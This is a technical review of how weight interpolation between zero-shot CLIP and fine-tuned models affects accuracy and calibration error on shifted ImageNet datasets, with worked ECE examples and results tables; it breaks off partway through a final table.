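# Calibration of classifiers made by interpolating zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

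## Interpolated classifiers and how calibration is measured

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In image classification, the two versions are usually a large pretrained model and a copy trained further on one task. The resulting network is the same size as each original and takes no more compute to run. Researchers use interpolation mainly because it improves accuracy on images that differ from the task's training images. It can also improve calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a network assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right.

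### From CLIP to WiSE-FT

Much of this work starts from CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training on image–caption pairs from the web raises the inner product between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, relative to the inner products with other images' captions. To make a classifier, someone writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and runs the captions through the text encoder. CLIP then scores a new image against every caption and predicts the class with the highest score. These raw class scores are the logits. The classifier is called zero-shot because it needs the names of the classes but no labelled examples of them.

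Someone with labelled examples can usually do better by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on those examples. Fine-tuning can change the whole network ("end-to-end") or only its last layer, the linear classifier. However, it can make the model less robust, meaning that its accuracy holds up less well on test images from other sources. In the CLIP paper, adapting the model to ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but slightly reduced average robustness.

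Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy in two steps, WiSE-FT (short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The first step is ordinary fine-tuning. The second takes the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and averages them, number by number:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the zero-shot model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. These two models are the endpoints, and any value of α between 0 and 1 gives an interpolated model. Trying another α requires averaging the two models' weights again, but no further training.

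Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This is a little surprising, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks that started from separate random weights typically gives something no better than a random guesser. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models are a special case because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the logits are linear in the weights that change, so averaging the weights gives exactly the same logits as averaging the two models' outputs (an output ensemble). This equality does not hold for end-to-end fine-tuning.

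The main experiment used CLIP's ViT-L/14 model with 336-by-336-pixel input, fine-tuned end-to-end on ImageNet. ImageNet is therefore the reference data. The other five test sets, which have the same kinds of classes but different pictures, are the shifted data. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test set | What it contains | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
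| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A fresh test set collected in the same way | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network got wrong | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
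| Average of the five shifts | | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.8 points on average across the shifted datasets. ImageNet-V2, the shifted dataset most similar to the training data, was the only one where accuracy did not fall. An equal mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5) beat both original models on every dataset. Choosing the best α after seeing the results adds little (87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the shifted datasets), and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for users without special knowledge of the task.

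The size of the gain depends on the model and the data. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, the equal mixture beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images instead of captions, the gain at α = 0.8 was 2.2 points. These results all measure accuracy. The paper's main argument uses confidence to help explain the gains, since the gap between the top two scores tends to be larger for the zero-shot model on shifted data and for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

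### Confidence and expected calibration error

Logits can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

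P(the prediction is right, given that its confidence is p) = p

If a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 of them should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are.

No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 to check this directly. The usual way round is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by the share of predictions it holds:

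ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. In an example with ten predictions and five bins of width 0.2, the two lowest bins are empty and contribute nothing.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
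| 0.4–0.6 | 0.42 right, 0.49 wrong, 0.59 right | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.050 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64 right, 0.69 wrong, 0.77 right | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.84 right, 0.89 wrong, 0.96 right, 0.99 wrong | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.168 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.228, or 22.8%, so the model is badly calibrated. For comparison, Guo and colleagues measured 6.28% and 5.48% for two convolutional networks on ImageNet, and typically found values between 4% and 10% across their datasets.

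ECE has a floor that is easy to compute. *Beyond ECE* (2026) rewrites the formula so that each bin contributes the absolute value of a sum:

ECE = (1/n) × Σₘ |Σ over i in Bₘ of (rightᵢ − confᵢ)|

where rightᵢ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The absolute value of a total is never larger than the total of the absolute values. Add everything up first and take the absolute value once at the end, and what comes out is |accuracy − mean confidence|. So ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap when no two bins err in opposite directions.

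The ten predictions show both cases. Their mean confidence is 0.728 and their accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.128. ECE is higher, at 0.228, because the lowest bin is underconfident, which partly offsets the other bins' overconfidence in the overall average. If the prediction at 0.59 were wrong instead of right, the lowest bin would be overconfident by as much as it was underconfident, so ECE would stay at 0.228. Accuracy would drop to 0.5, and the overall gap would widen to 0.228, the same as ECE.

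In real systems, ECE is often close to its lower bound, the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.790, an accuracy of 0.518 and an ECE of 0.278 on 23,391 candidate answers from multi-agent deliberation. The gap is 0.272, so nearly all of the calibration error is systematic overconfidence, which is easy to correct.

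### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, a fix that takes little compute, divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |

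Confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.63, but the predicted class is always the first, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Accuracy is therefore the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, only temperature scaling never changes a prediction.

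To choose T, practitioners hold out some labelled data and pick the value that gives the lowest log loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the true class). Mattei and Loureiro show that the search is easy, with exactly one best temperature as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, fitting T pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, which is a risk when the held-out set is very small.

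Temperature scaling works remarkably well for such a crude method. On the two ImageNet networks above, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce ECE from 6.28% to 1.99% and from 5.48% to 1.86%, in a fraction of a second. No other method they tried did as well on those two networks, though in about half of their other tests, on images and text, at least one other method reached a lower ECE. Its speed and solid results make temperature scaling the obvious baseline for other techniques meant to improve calibration. However, as Guo and colleagues state, it assumes that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, and shifted data violate this assumption by definition.

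An experiment in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows why the baseline matters. The team trained networks on ImageNet with and without label smoothing, which spreads a little of each label's probability over the wrong classes and so makes the network less confident. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the smoothed networks had the lowest ECE. But after the team temperature-scaled every network on clean ImageNet data, the network without smoothing was best at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had lowered confidence across the board, which temperature scaling does better. The same might be true of interpolation.

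### What ECE misses

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. For the ten predictions above, it is 0.128 with one bin, 0.228 with five, 0.274 with ten, and 0.484 with a separate bin for each prediction, and none of these is the true value.

ECE estimates are subject to two opposing biases. Coarse bins make ECE too low, because a bin can hold overconfident and underconfident predictions whose errors cancel. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that binned ECE is lower than the unbinned value unless all the errors within each bin have the same sign. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) construct an extreme case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also find that a recalibrated ImageNet network has a calibration error of about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins show that the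 error is at least twice that.

Very fine bins have the opposite problem. Each bin holds few predictions, so its accuracy is noisy, and the noise adds to the gap even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a theorem that no estimator of the version of ECE that squares the gaps can be reliably accurate on every possible data distribution, however large the sample. In practice, one has to assume that the true curve of accuracy against confidence is reasonably smooth, and use the same bins for all the models in a comparison.

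Comparing models can be unfair even with the same bins, because the noise in ECE depends on accuracy and is worst in bins where the model is right about half the time. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for one family of networks after temperature scaling, the number of bins determined whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated. They show that for models that are right more than half the time, higher accuracy generally means less upward bias in ECE. An interpolated model is usually more accurate on shifted data than the fine-tuned one, so it gets a small advantage unrelated to calibration. This should matter most when both the test set and the real differences in calibration are small.

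Accuracy also affects ECE much more directly. Suppose the fine-tuned model is overconfident in every bin on shifted data, so that its ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If interpolation raises accuracy from 68.6% to 76.9%, as in the table of WiSE-FT results, while mean confidence stays the same and every bin remains overconfident, ECE falls by 8.3 points. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) saw this effect in *Re-Examining Calibration* when they resampled the predictions of an overconfident question-answering system to get test sets with different accuracies. ECE fell as accuracy rose, even though the system hadn't changed. A drop in ECE after interpolation is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports accuracy and mean confidence.

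Offsetting biases can also make a model's calibration look robust if one sees only the results on shifted data. Networks tend to become more overconfident as data move away from what they trained on. Minderer and colleagues found that one model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Its ECE improved as the images became more corrupted, because the usual drift towards overconfidence offset the initial underconfidence. So when an interpolated model has a low ECE on sketches, it's worth checking its ECE on ImageNet too.

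Two other scores, log loss and the Brier score, don't use bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Neither score measures calibration alone, since both also reward a model for being accurate and decisive.

### Calibration and ranking

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats, and a model that predicts "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no information about which three answers are wrong.

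This model cannot rank its right answers above its wrong ones. The standard measure of this ability is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten predictions in the worked example do worse. They form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in only 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.375. The deliberating agents had the opposite problem, with poor calibration but a respectable AUROC of 0.721.

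Si and colleagues give an example in which lowering ECE did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They took a question-answering system trained on one dataset and tested it on another, HotpotQA, where it got about a quarter of the answers right. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 41.0% to 12.5% by squeezing every confidence into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, around the overall accuracy, with right and wrong answers mixed together. The team's own metric, which averages the errors on right and wrong answers separately, fell only from 45.7% to 45.5%. Whether that makes ECE a bad metric is debatable, since a system that is right a quarter of the time arguably should report low confidence.

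Temperature scaling mostly cannot improve how a model ranks its predictions by confidence. With two classes, it leaves the order unchanged. With more classes, it can swap some pairs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling, and 0.411 and 0.428 after scaling with T = 3. According to the paper, such swaps should affect very few inputs. Averaging weights is not limited in this way, because it can change the logits differently for each class and image. Temperature scaling the fine-tuned model is therefore unlikely to match an interpolated model that ranks its answers much better, but it might match one that only has a lower ECE.

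We need evidence on three questions about interpolated models. How much does interpolation reduce calibration error, on which data, and compared with which endpoint? Would temperature scaling the fine-tuned model reduce it as much, without averaging any weights? And does better calibration cause the gain in accuracy, result from it, or share a cause with it?

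## How confident the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are on shifted data

An interpolated model's overconfidence may come from the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model or both. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared the mean confidence and accuracy of both models on ImageNet and its five shifted versions. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16, a smaller model than the one in the WiSE-FT table.

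The zero-shot model was close to calibrated. The fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was about 37%, but its mean confidence was above 70%. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so its ECE there was at least about 33%.

Part of that gap comes from lost accuracy. The zero-shot model gets 49.8% of ImageNet-A right, 13 points more than the fine-tuned model. If the zero-shot model's confidence there is also around 50%, as "close to calibrated" implies, then fine-tuning raised confidence by 20 points or more even as accuracy fell. ImageNet-A is probably near the worst case, though. Fine-tuning the same model lowered accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-R, 3.4 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet Sketch, and raised it by 9 on ImageNet-V2.

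### Margins and probabilities

Wortsman and colleagues seem to have found that the margin, the gap between the top two logits, was larger for the zero-shot model on shifted data and for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. They concluded that each model is more confident than the other where it is more accurate, which is desirable when averaging the two.

Both findings can be true, because a margin is not a probability. The softmax compares the top class with every other class, and the margin only covers the runner-up. If gapⱼ is the distance in logits from the top class down to class j, then

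confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapⱼ))

Here are two invented models with 200 classes, the number in ImageNet-A.

| | Gap to the runner-up | Gap to each of the other 198 classes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 21% |
| Model B | 1 | 10 | 73% |

Model A has twice model B's margin but less than a third of its confidence, because its 198 lower-ranked classes are each improbable but together take up most of the probability. A zero-shot model that gives many captions similar scores could resemble model A, and a network trained heavily on ImageNet labels could resemble model B.

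The two teams also looked at different fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues measured margins after training only the last layer, the linear classifier, because averaging weights is then the same as averaging logits. Training only that layer changes the model much less than training the whole network. On ImageNet-A, where Lin and colleagues found the most striking overconfidence, the linear classifier got 76.1% right, close to the zero-shot model's 77.7%, while the same network fine-tuned end-to-end got 65.4%. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the training.

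The zero-shot model is more accurate on most of the shifted datasets, so it should be more confident there. A large margin is therefore not in itself a calibration error, but it does affect averaging. When two models disagree and their logits are averaged, the average tends to agree with the one that has the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues checked the images on which the endpoints disagreed, with α = 0.5. On every shifted dataset except ImageNet-V2, the average agreed with the zero-shot model more often than with the linear classifier. On ImageNet, it agreed more often with the linear classifier.

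Lin and colleagues worry that this balance fails after end-to-end fine-tuning, because the overconfident model has too much influence on the images it gets wrong. Their remedy, BANG, limits overconfidence during fine-tuning, before averaging.

### Is zero-shot CLIP well calibrated?

Lin and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models. Other groups have since trained the same kind of network on other collections of captioned images, and the resulting models vary a lot. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, studied 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. They found that CLIP models are not consistently better calibrated than the other classifiers. Models trained on 80 million image-caption pairs from LAION, an open collection, were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers.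 CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data.

The follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), gives average results for large zero-shot models on ImageNet and its shifted versions. The last column shows ECE after fitting a temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images. All figures are percentages.

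| Model | Training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 68 | 17 | 6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 72 | 11 | 4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72 | 3 | 4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered by another network | 78 | 7 | 4 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | WebLI, Google's collection | 75 | 7 | 4 |
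| ViTamin-L | DataComp-1B, a public collection | 79 | 21 | 17 |

Three of these models have the same architecture and 72% accuracy, yet their ECEs are 3%, 6% and 11%. A single temperature brings all three to 4% or 5%, so they differ mostly in overall confidence, which is easy to change. ViTamin-L, a newer design, is the most accurate model in the table but by far the worst calibrated, and temperature scaling barely helps.

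The overall level of confidence might be off because of how CLIP scales its logits. CLIP compares an image with a caption by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by 100 to get a logit. If a picture has similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 with two captions, the logits are 30 and 27, and the softmax makes the first class about 20 times as probable as the second. With a multiplier of 65, it would be only about 7 times as probable. The multiplier is set during pretraining, when CLIP learns to match images with captions, and the same value may not suit a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

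In *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether one temperature per model is enough. They fitted a temperature on ImageNet for each of nine open reproductions of CLIP, then used it unchanged on three other datasets with a variety of captions. ECE fell from 3.2–6.7% to 1.4–3.1% for the seven vision transformers, and from about 27% to 6–8% for two convolutional networks trained on much smaller collections. For the two models whose temperatures they plotted, the best values were around 1.35 and 1.55 and hardly changed across datasets and captions. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so these zero-shot models were overconfident before the correction.

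A temperature fitted on labelled data from each test dataset did better still, with an ECE of 0.7% to 1.7% for the transformers. But it's encouraging that a correction learned on ImageNet carried over at all. Tu and colleagues also found that fitting a temperature on ordinary ImageNet images lowered the calibration error of zero-shot CLIP models on shifted data, even on ImageNet-A, where it didn't clearly improve other kinds of model. After temperature scaling, zero-shot models were also better calibrated than fine-tuned models of similar accuracy.

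An average over several shifted datasets can hide poor calibration on one of them. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports zero-shot results for CLIP's ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Its ECE is excellent on ImageNet-V2 (3.0%), ImageNet-R (1.0%) and ImageNet Sketch (3.1%), but it is 21.2% on ImageNet-A, where accuracy is 21.9%. The mean of the four ECE values is 7.1%, well above the first three and far below the ImageNet-A value. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a different ResNet-50 misclassified, so perhaps CLIP's version makes some of the same confident mistakes.

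Results for newer models are also mixed. SigLIP is trained to score each image–caption pair separately as a match or not, rather than to divide probability among captions. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found SigLIP worse calibrated than two CLIP-style models when all three used the same temperature. This puts SigLIP at a disadvantage because its scores have a different scale. In the table above, SigLIP is about as well calibrated as OpenAI's CLIP before scaling and slightly better after it.

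The claim that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated is roughly true of OpenAI's vision transformers on most shifted versions of ImageNet, but it would need checking for other zero-shot models. If the zero-shot model is badly overconfident, mixing in more of its weights is not an obvious way to improve calibration.

### Does fine-tuning always make calibration worse?

In their two papers, Tu, Deng and Gedeon give opposite descriptions of how fine-tuning affects calibration. In the first, they write that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have "higher classification accuracy and lower calibration error" on each test set. In the second, they report higher accuracy "but increased calibration error across all test sets".

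The first version is almost certainly a slip. It appears under a heading about a trade-off between calibration and classification, and there is no trade-off if both improve. The same paragraph adds that some fine-tuned models are better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, which makes sense as an exception only if fine-tuning usually makes calibration worse. The second paper keeps the heading, corrects the sentence and changes "some" to "few".

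However, a higher ECE can mean either overconfidence or underconfidence. The fine-tuned models in Tu and colleagues' collection were generally more accurate than the zero-shot ones on shifted data too, unlike those of Lin and Wortsman. Tu and colleagues used public models with a mixture of training recipes, including some with an extra round of fine-tuning on about 12,000 ImageNet classes. If accuracy rises more than confidence does, the result is underconfidence, which also raises ECE.

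*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that recent image classifiers such as ConvNeXt are often underconfident on ordinary images. As the images were corrupted more severely, accuracy fell and so did ECE, because the models' low confidence matched their accuracy better. These classifiers are not fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but they show that one can't assume the fine-tuned endpoint is overconfident without measuring it.

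Lighter forms of tuning give mixed results. Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and replaces some words of the caption with vectors learned from labelled images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that prompt tuning slightly improved calibration on four shifted versions of ImageNet, with a mean ECE of 3.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 3.0% for a prompt-tuned model with no calibration method added. The paper's own method lowered this to 2.0%. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result on the same four kinds of shift for CoOp, a well-known prompt-tuning method. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, mean ECE rose from 4.8% for the zero-shot model to 6.6% after tuning.

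The difference may come from the tuning method or the choice of classes. Either way, both effects are far smaller than the 33-point gap on ImageNet-A, so prompt tuning is a poor stand-in for fine-tuning the whole network.

### Why fine-tuning raises confidence

Fine-tuning usually minimises log loss. At first, the best way to reduce the loss is to classify more training images correctly. But the loss on a correctly classified image is still above zero unless the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between the logits long after the predictions have stopped changing. The extra confidence may be harmless on the training images, nearly all of which the model now gets right, but it carries over to sketches and odd photographs, where the model makes many more mistakes.

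Earlier work attributed overconfidence to growth in the norm of the logits, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Murugesan and colleagues show that the norm alone can't explain it. Adding 10 to every logit raises the norm if none was negative, but doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The researchers propose looking instead at the range, which is the highest logit minus the lowest. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the range and raises the confidence.

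Their measurements fit this account. They studied prompt tuning, adapters (small trainable modules that work on CLIP's output vectors) and test-time tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each unlabelled test image. When these methods worsened calibration, the norm of the logits had typically fallen and their range had grown.

The logit range is only a rough guide to confidence, though, because it depends on the lowest logit, which hardly affects the top probability. The logits 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84. Changing the 1 to −10 increases the range from 3 to 14 but raises confidence only to 0.88. Stretching all the gaps near the top raises confidence more, and a wider range often indicates that these gaps have grown.

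Murugesan and colleagues also ran both the zero-shot and tuned models on each test image and rescaled the tuned model's logits to span exactly the zero-shot range. This amounts to a separate temperature for every image, chosen without labels, and it never changes a prediction. These are the mean ECEs for ViT-B/16 on the four shifted datasets, in percent. The zero-shot model has a mean ECE of 4.8% and an accuracy of 57.2%.

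| Tuning method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with the zero-shot range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp (prompt tuning) | 58.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| TaskRes (adapter) | 58.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| CLIP-Adapter (adapter) | 50.6 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Restoring the range brought CoOp's calibration error almost back to the zero-shot level and CLIP-Adapter's slightly below it, but undid less than half of the increase for TaskRes. Narrowing the range further made calibration much worse. With CLIP's ResNet-50, halving the range raised the ECE that Murugesan and colleagues measured for CoOp from 7.8% to 24.4%, and quartering it raised the ECE to 37.7%. So the zero-shot range, which is narrower than the tuned one, is close to the right width, at least for OpenAI's models.

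*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different quantity, entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. For five methods that adapt CLIP at test time, moving the average entropy back towards its zero-shot level gave the lowest average ECE on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

### Following confidence through training

All these comparisons look at a model before and after tuning. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, followed one through the whole process. They used MaPLe, a method that learns prompts for both the text and the image encoder, on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. They trained on some of the car models and kept others back as unseen classes. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they measured accuracy, ECE and the average distance between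 the tuned model's logits and the original CLIP's:

z = (1/N) × Σᵢ |tuned logitᵢ − original logitᵢ|

where N is the number of classes. They call z the logit shift.

| Stage | Logit shift | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Small | Rises quickly | Falls, especially on unseen classes |
| Middle | Keeps growing | Levels off on training classes, changes slowly on unseen ones | Reaches its lowest point, then rises |
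| Late | Keeps growing | Flat on training classes, falls on unseen ones | Rises markedly |

Early fine-tuning made the model both more accurate and better calibrated, so not every departure from CLIP harms calibration. Calibration worsened when accuracy had stopped improving but the logits kept changing, as one would expect with log loss. This pattern might explain why studies of prompt tuning disagree, since their results could depend on when training stopped.

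This evidence comes from one method on one dataset, and Lv and colleagues call it "illustrative rather than causal". They then used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another, to test five tuning methods on four datasets. Logit shift and ECE shared some information in every case. This is limited support for a causal link, because both quantities change during training and would share information even if neither affected the other.

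Better evidence comes from using the logit shift to correct confidence. Lv and colleagues multiply each image's logits by a factor that shrinks as z grows, with the same settings everywhere. On shifted data, this reduced the mean ECE over the five tuning methods from 4.2% to 3.3%. But part of that improvement could come from lowering confidence in general, rather than from lowering it more for the images that had moved furthest. On the classes used in training, an ordinary temperature fitted separately for each dataset did slightly better, with a mean ECE of 3.0% against 3.3%. That temperature had the advantage of being fitted with labels, but it was the same for every image in a dataset.

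If distance from CLIP's logits causes the overconfidence, interpolation should reduce it almost by construction. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging weights is the same as averaging logits, so the interpolated model's logit shift is α times the fine-tuned model's. An equal mixture has exactly half the shift on every image. End-to-end fine-tuning does not guarantee this, so the interpolated model has to be measured.

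## Calibration error measured before and after interpolation

The most direct measurement comes from Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs and averaged the result with the zero-shot weights, choosing the α that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet. They measured accuracy and ECE, both as percentages, on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

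| Test set | Zero-shot ECE | Fine-tuned ECE | Interpolated ECE | Fine-tuned accuracy | Interpolated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.4 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 9.7 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 8.5 | 25.4 | 13.9 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| ObjectNet | 7.8 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
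| Average of the five shifts | 7.4 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Interpolation cut the fine-tuned model's average ECE on shifted data from 21.9% to 12.1% and raised its accuracy by 4.9 points. Both measures improved on all six test sets.

However, the zero-shot model was better calibrated than the interpolated one on all six datasets. Interpolation closed about two-thirds of the gap in average ECE between the fine-tuned and zero-shot models. The reason to prefer the interpolated model is its accuracy, which was 4 points higher than the zero-shot model's on the shifted datasets and almost 14 points higher on ImageNet.

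The choice of bins probably matters little here. The same team used ten bins, according to *General Response*, their replies to reviewers of an earlier version. Switching to bins with equal numbers of predictions changed ECE on shifted data by less than 0.2 points for the zero-shot model and three fine-tuned ones. They did not repeat the check on interpolated models, but a drop of almost ten points is far too large to come from binning alone.

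### How much of the drop comes from accuracy

Part of this drop could come from the higher accuracy alone. Oh and colleagues don't report mean confidence, but it equals accuracy plus ECE if each model is overconfident in every bin. Under that assumption, mean confidence is 57.5 + 21.9 = 79.4% for the fine-tuned model and 62.4 + 12.1 = 74.5% for the interpolated model. Confidence fell by 4.9 points and accuracy rose by the same amount, so each accounts for about half of the reduction in ECE.

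The even split is an average over datasets that differ widely. The figures below are in percentage points, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Test set | Drop in ECE | Due to higher accuracy | Due to lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.2 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 11.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| ObjectNet | 12.3 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
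| Average | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Lower confidence accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration on ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning had not reduced accuracy, and for about two-thirds of it on sketches and ObjectNet.

On ImageNet-R, unlike on the other datasets, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. Under the assumption, this means the interpolated model was *more* confident than the fine-tuned one. That could be true, since the zero-shot model is very good at recognising renditions and its confidence about them may be justified. But the assumption could also be wrong for this dataset.

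The assumption may not hold for the interpolated models. In *General Response*, the team describe their conventionally fine-tuned models as overconfident across all the data, which fits what Lin and colleagues found for the same architecture, but they do not say this about the interpolated models. If an interpolated model is underconfident in some bins, its mean confidence is lower than accuracy plus ECE, and interpolation reduced confidence by more than the table indicates. Publishing the mean confidence for each dataset would settle the question.

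### Other fine-tuning methods

Standard fine-tuning gave interpolation a lot to fix. Oh and colleagues also applied interpolation to models from three other methods designed to hold up better on shifted data:

- LP-FT trains a new linear classifier with the image encoder frozen, then trains both together.
- FLYP keeps CLIP's original training objective and matches each training image to a caption made from its class name.
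- CaRot, the team's own method, adds two terms to FLYP's objective. One pushes the last layer of the image encoder towards an orthogonal matrix, so that the image vectors vary in more directions. The other, self-distillation, trains the model to imitate the softer predictions of a slowly updated average of its own past weights.

These are averages over the five shifted datasets, in percent.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
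|---|---|---|---|---|
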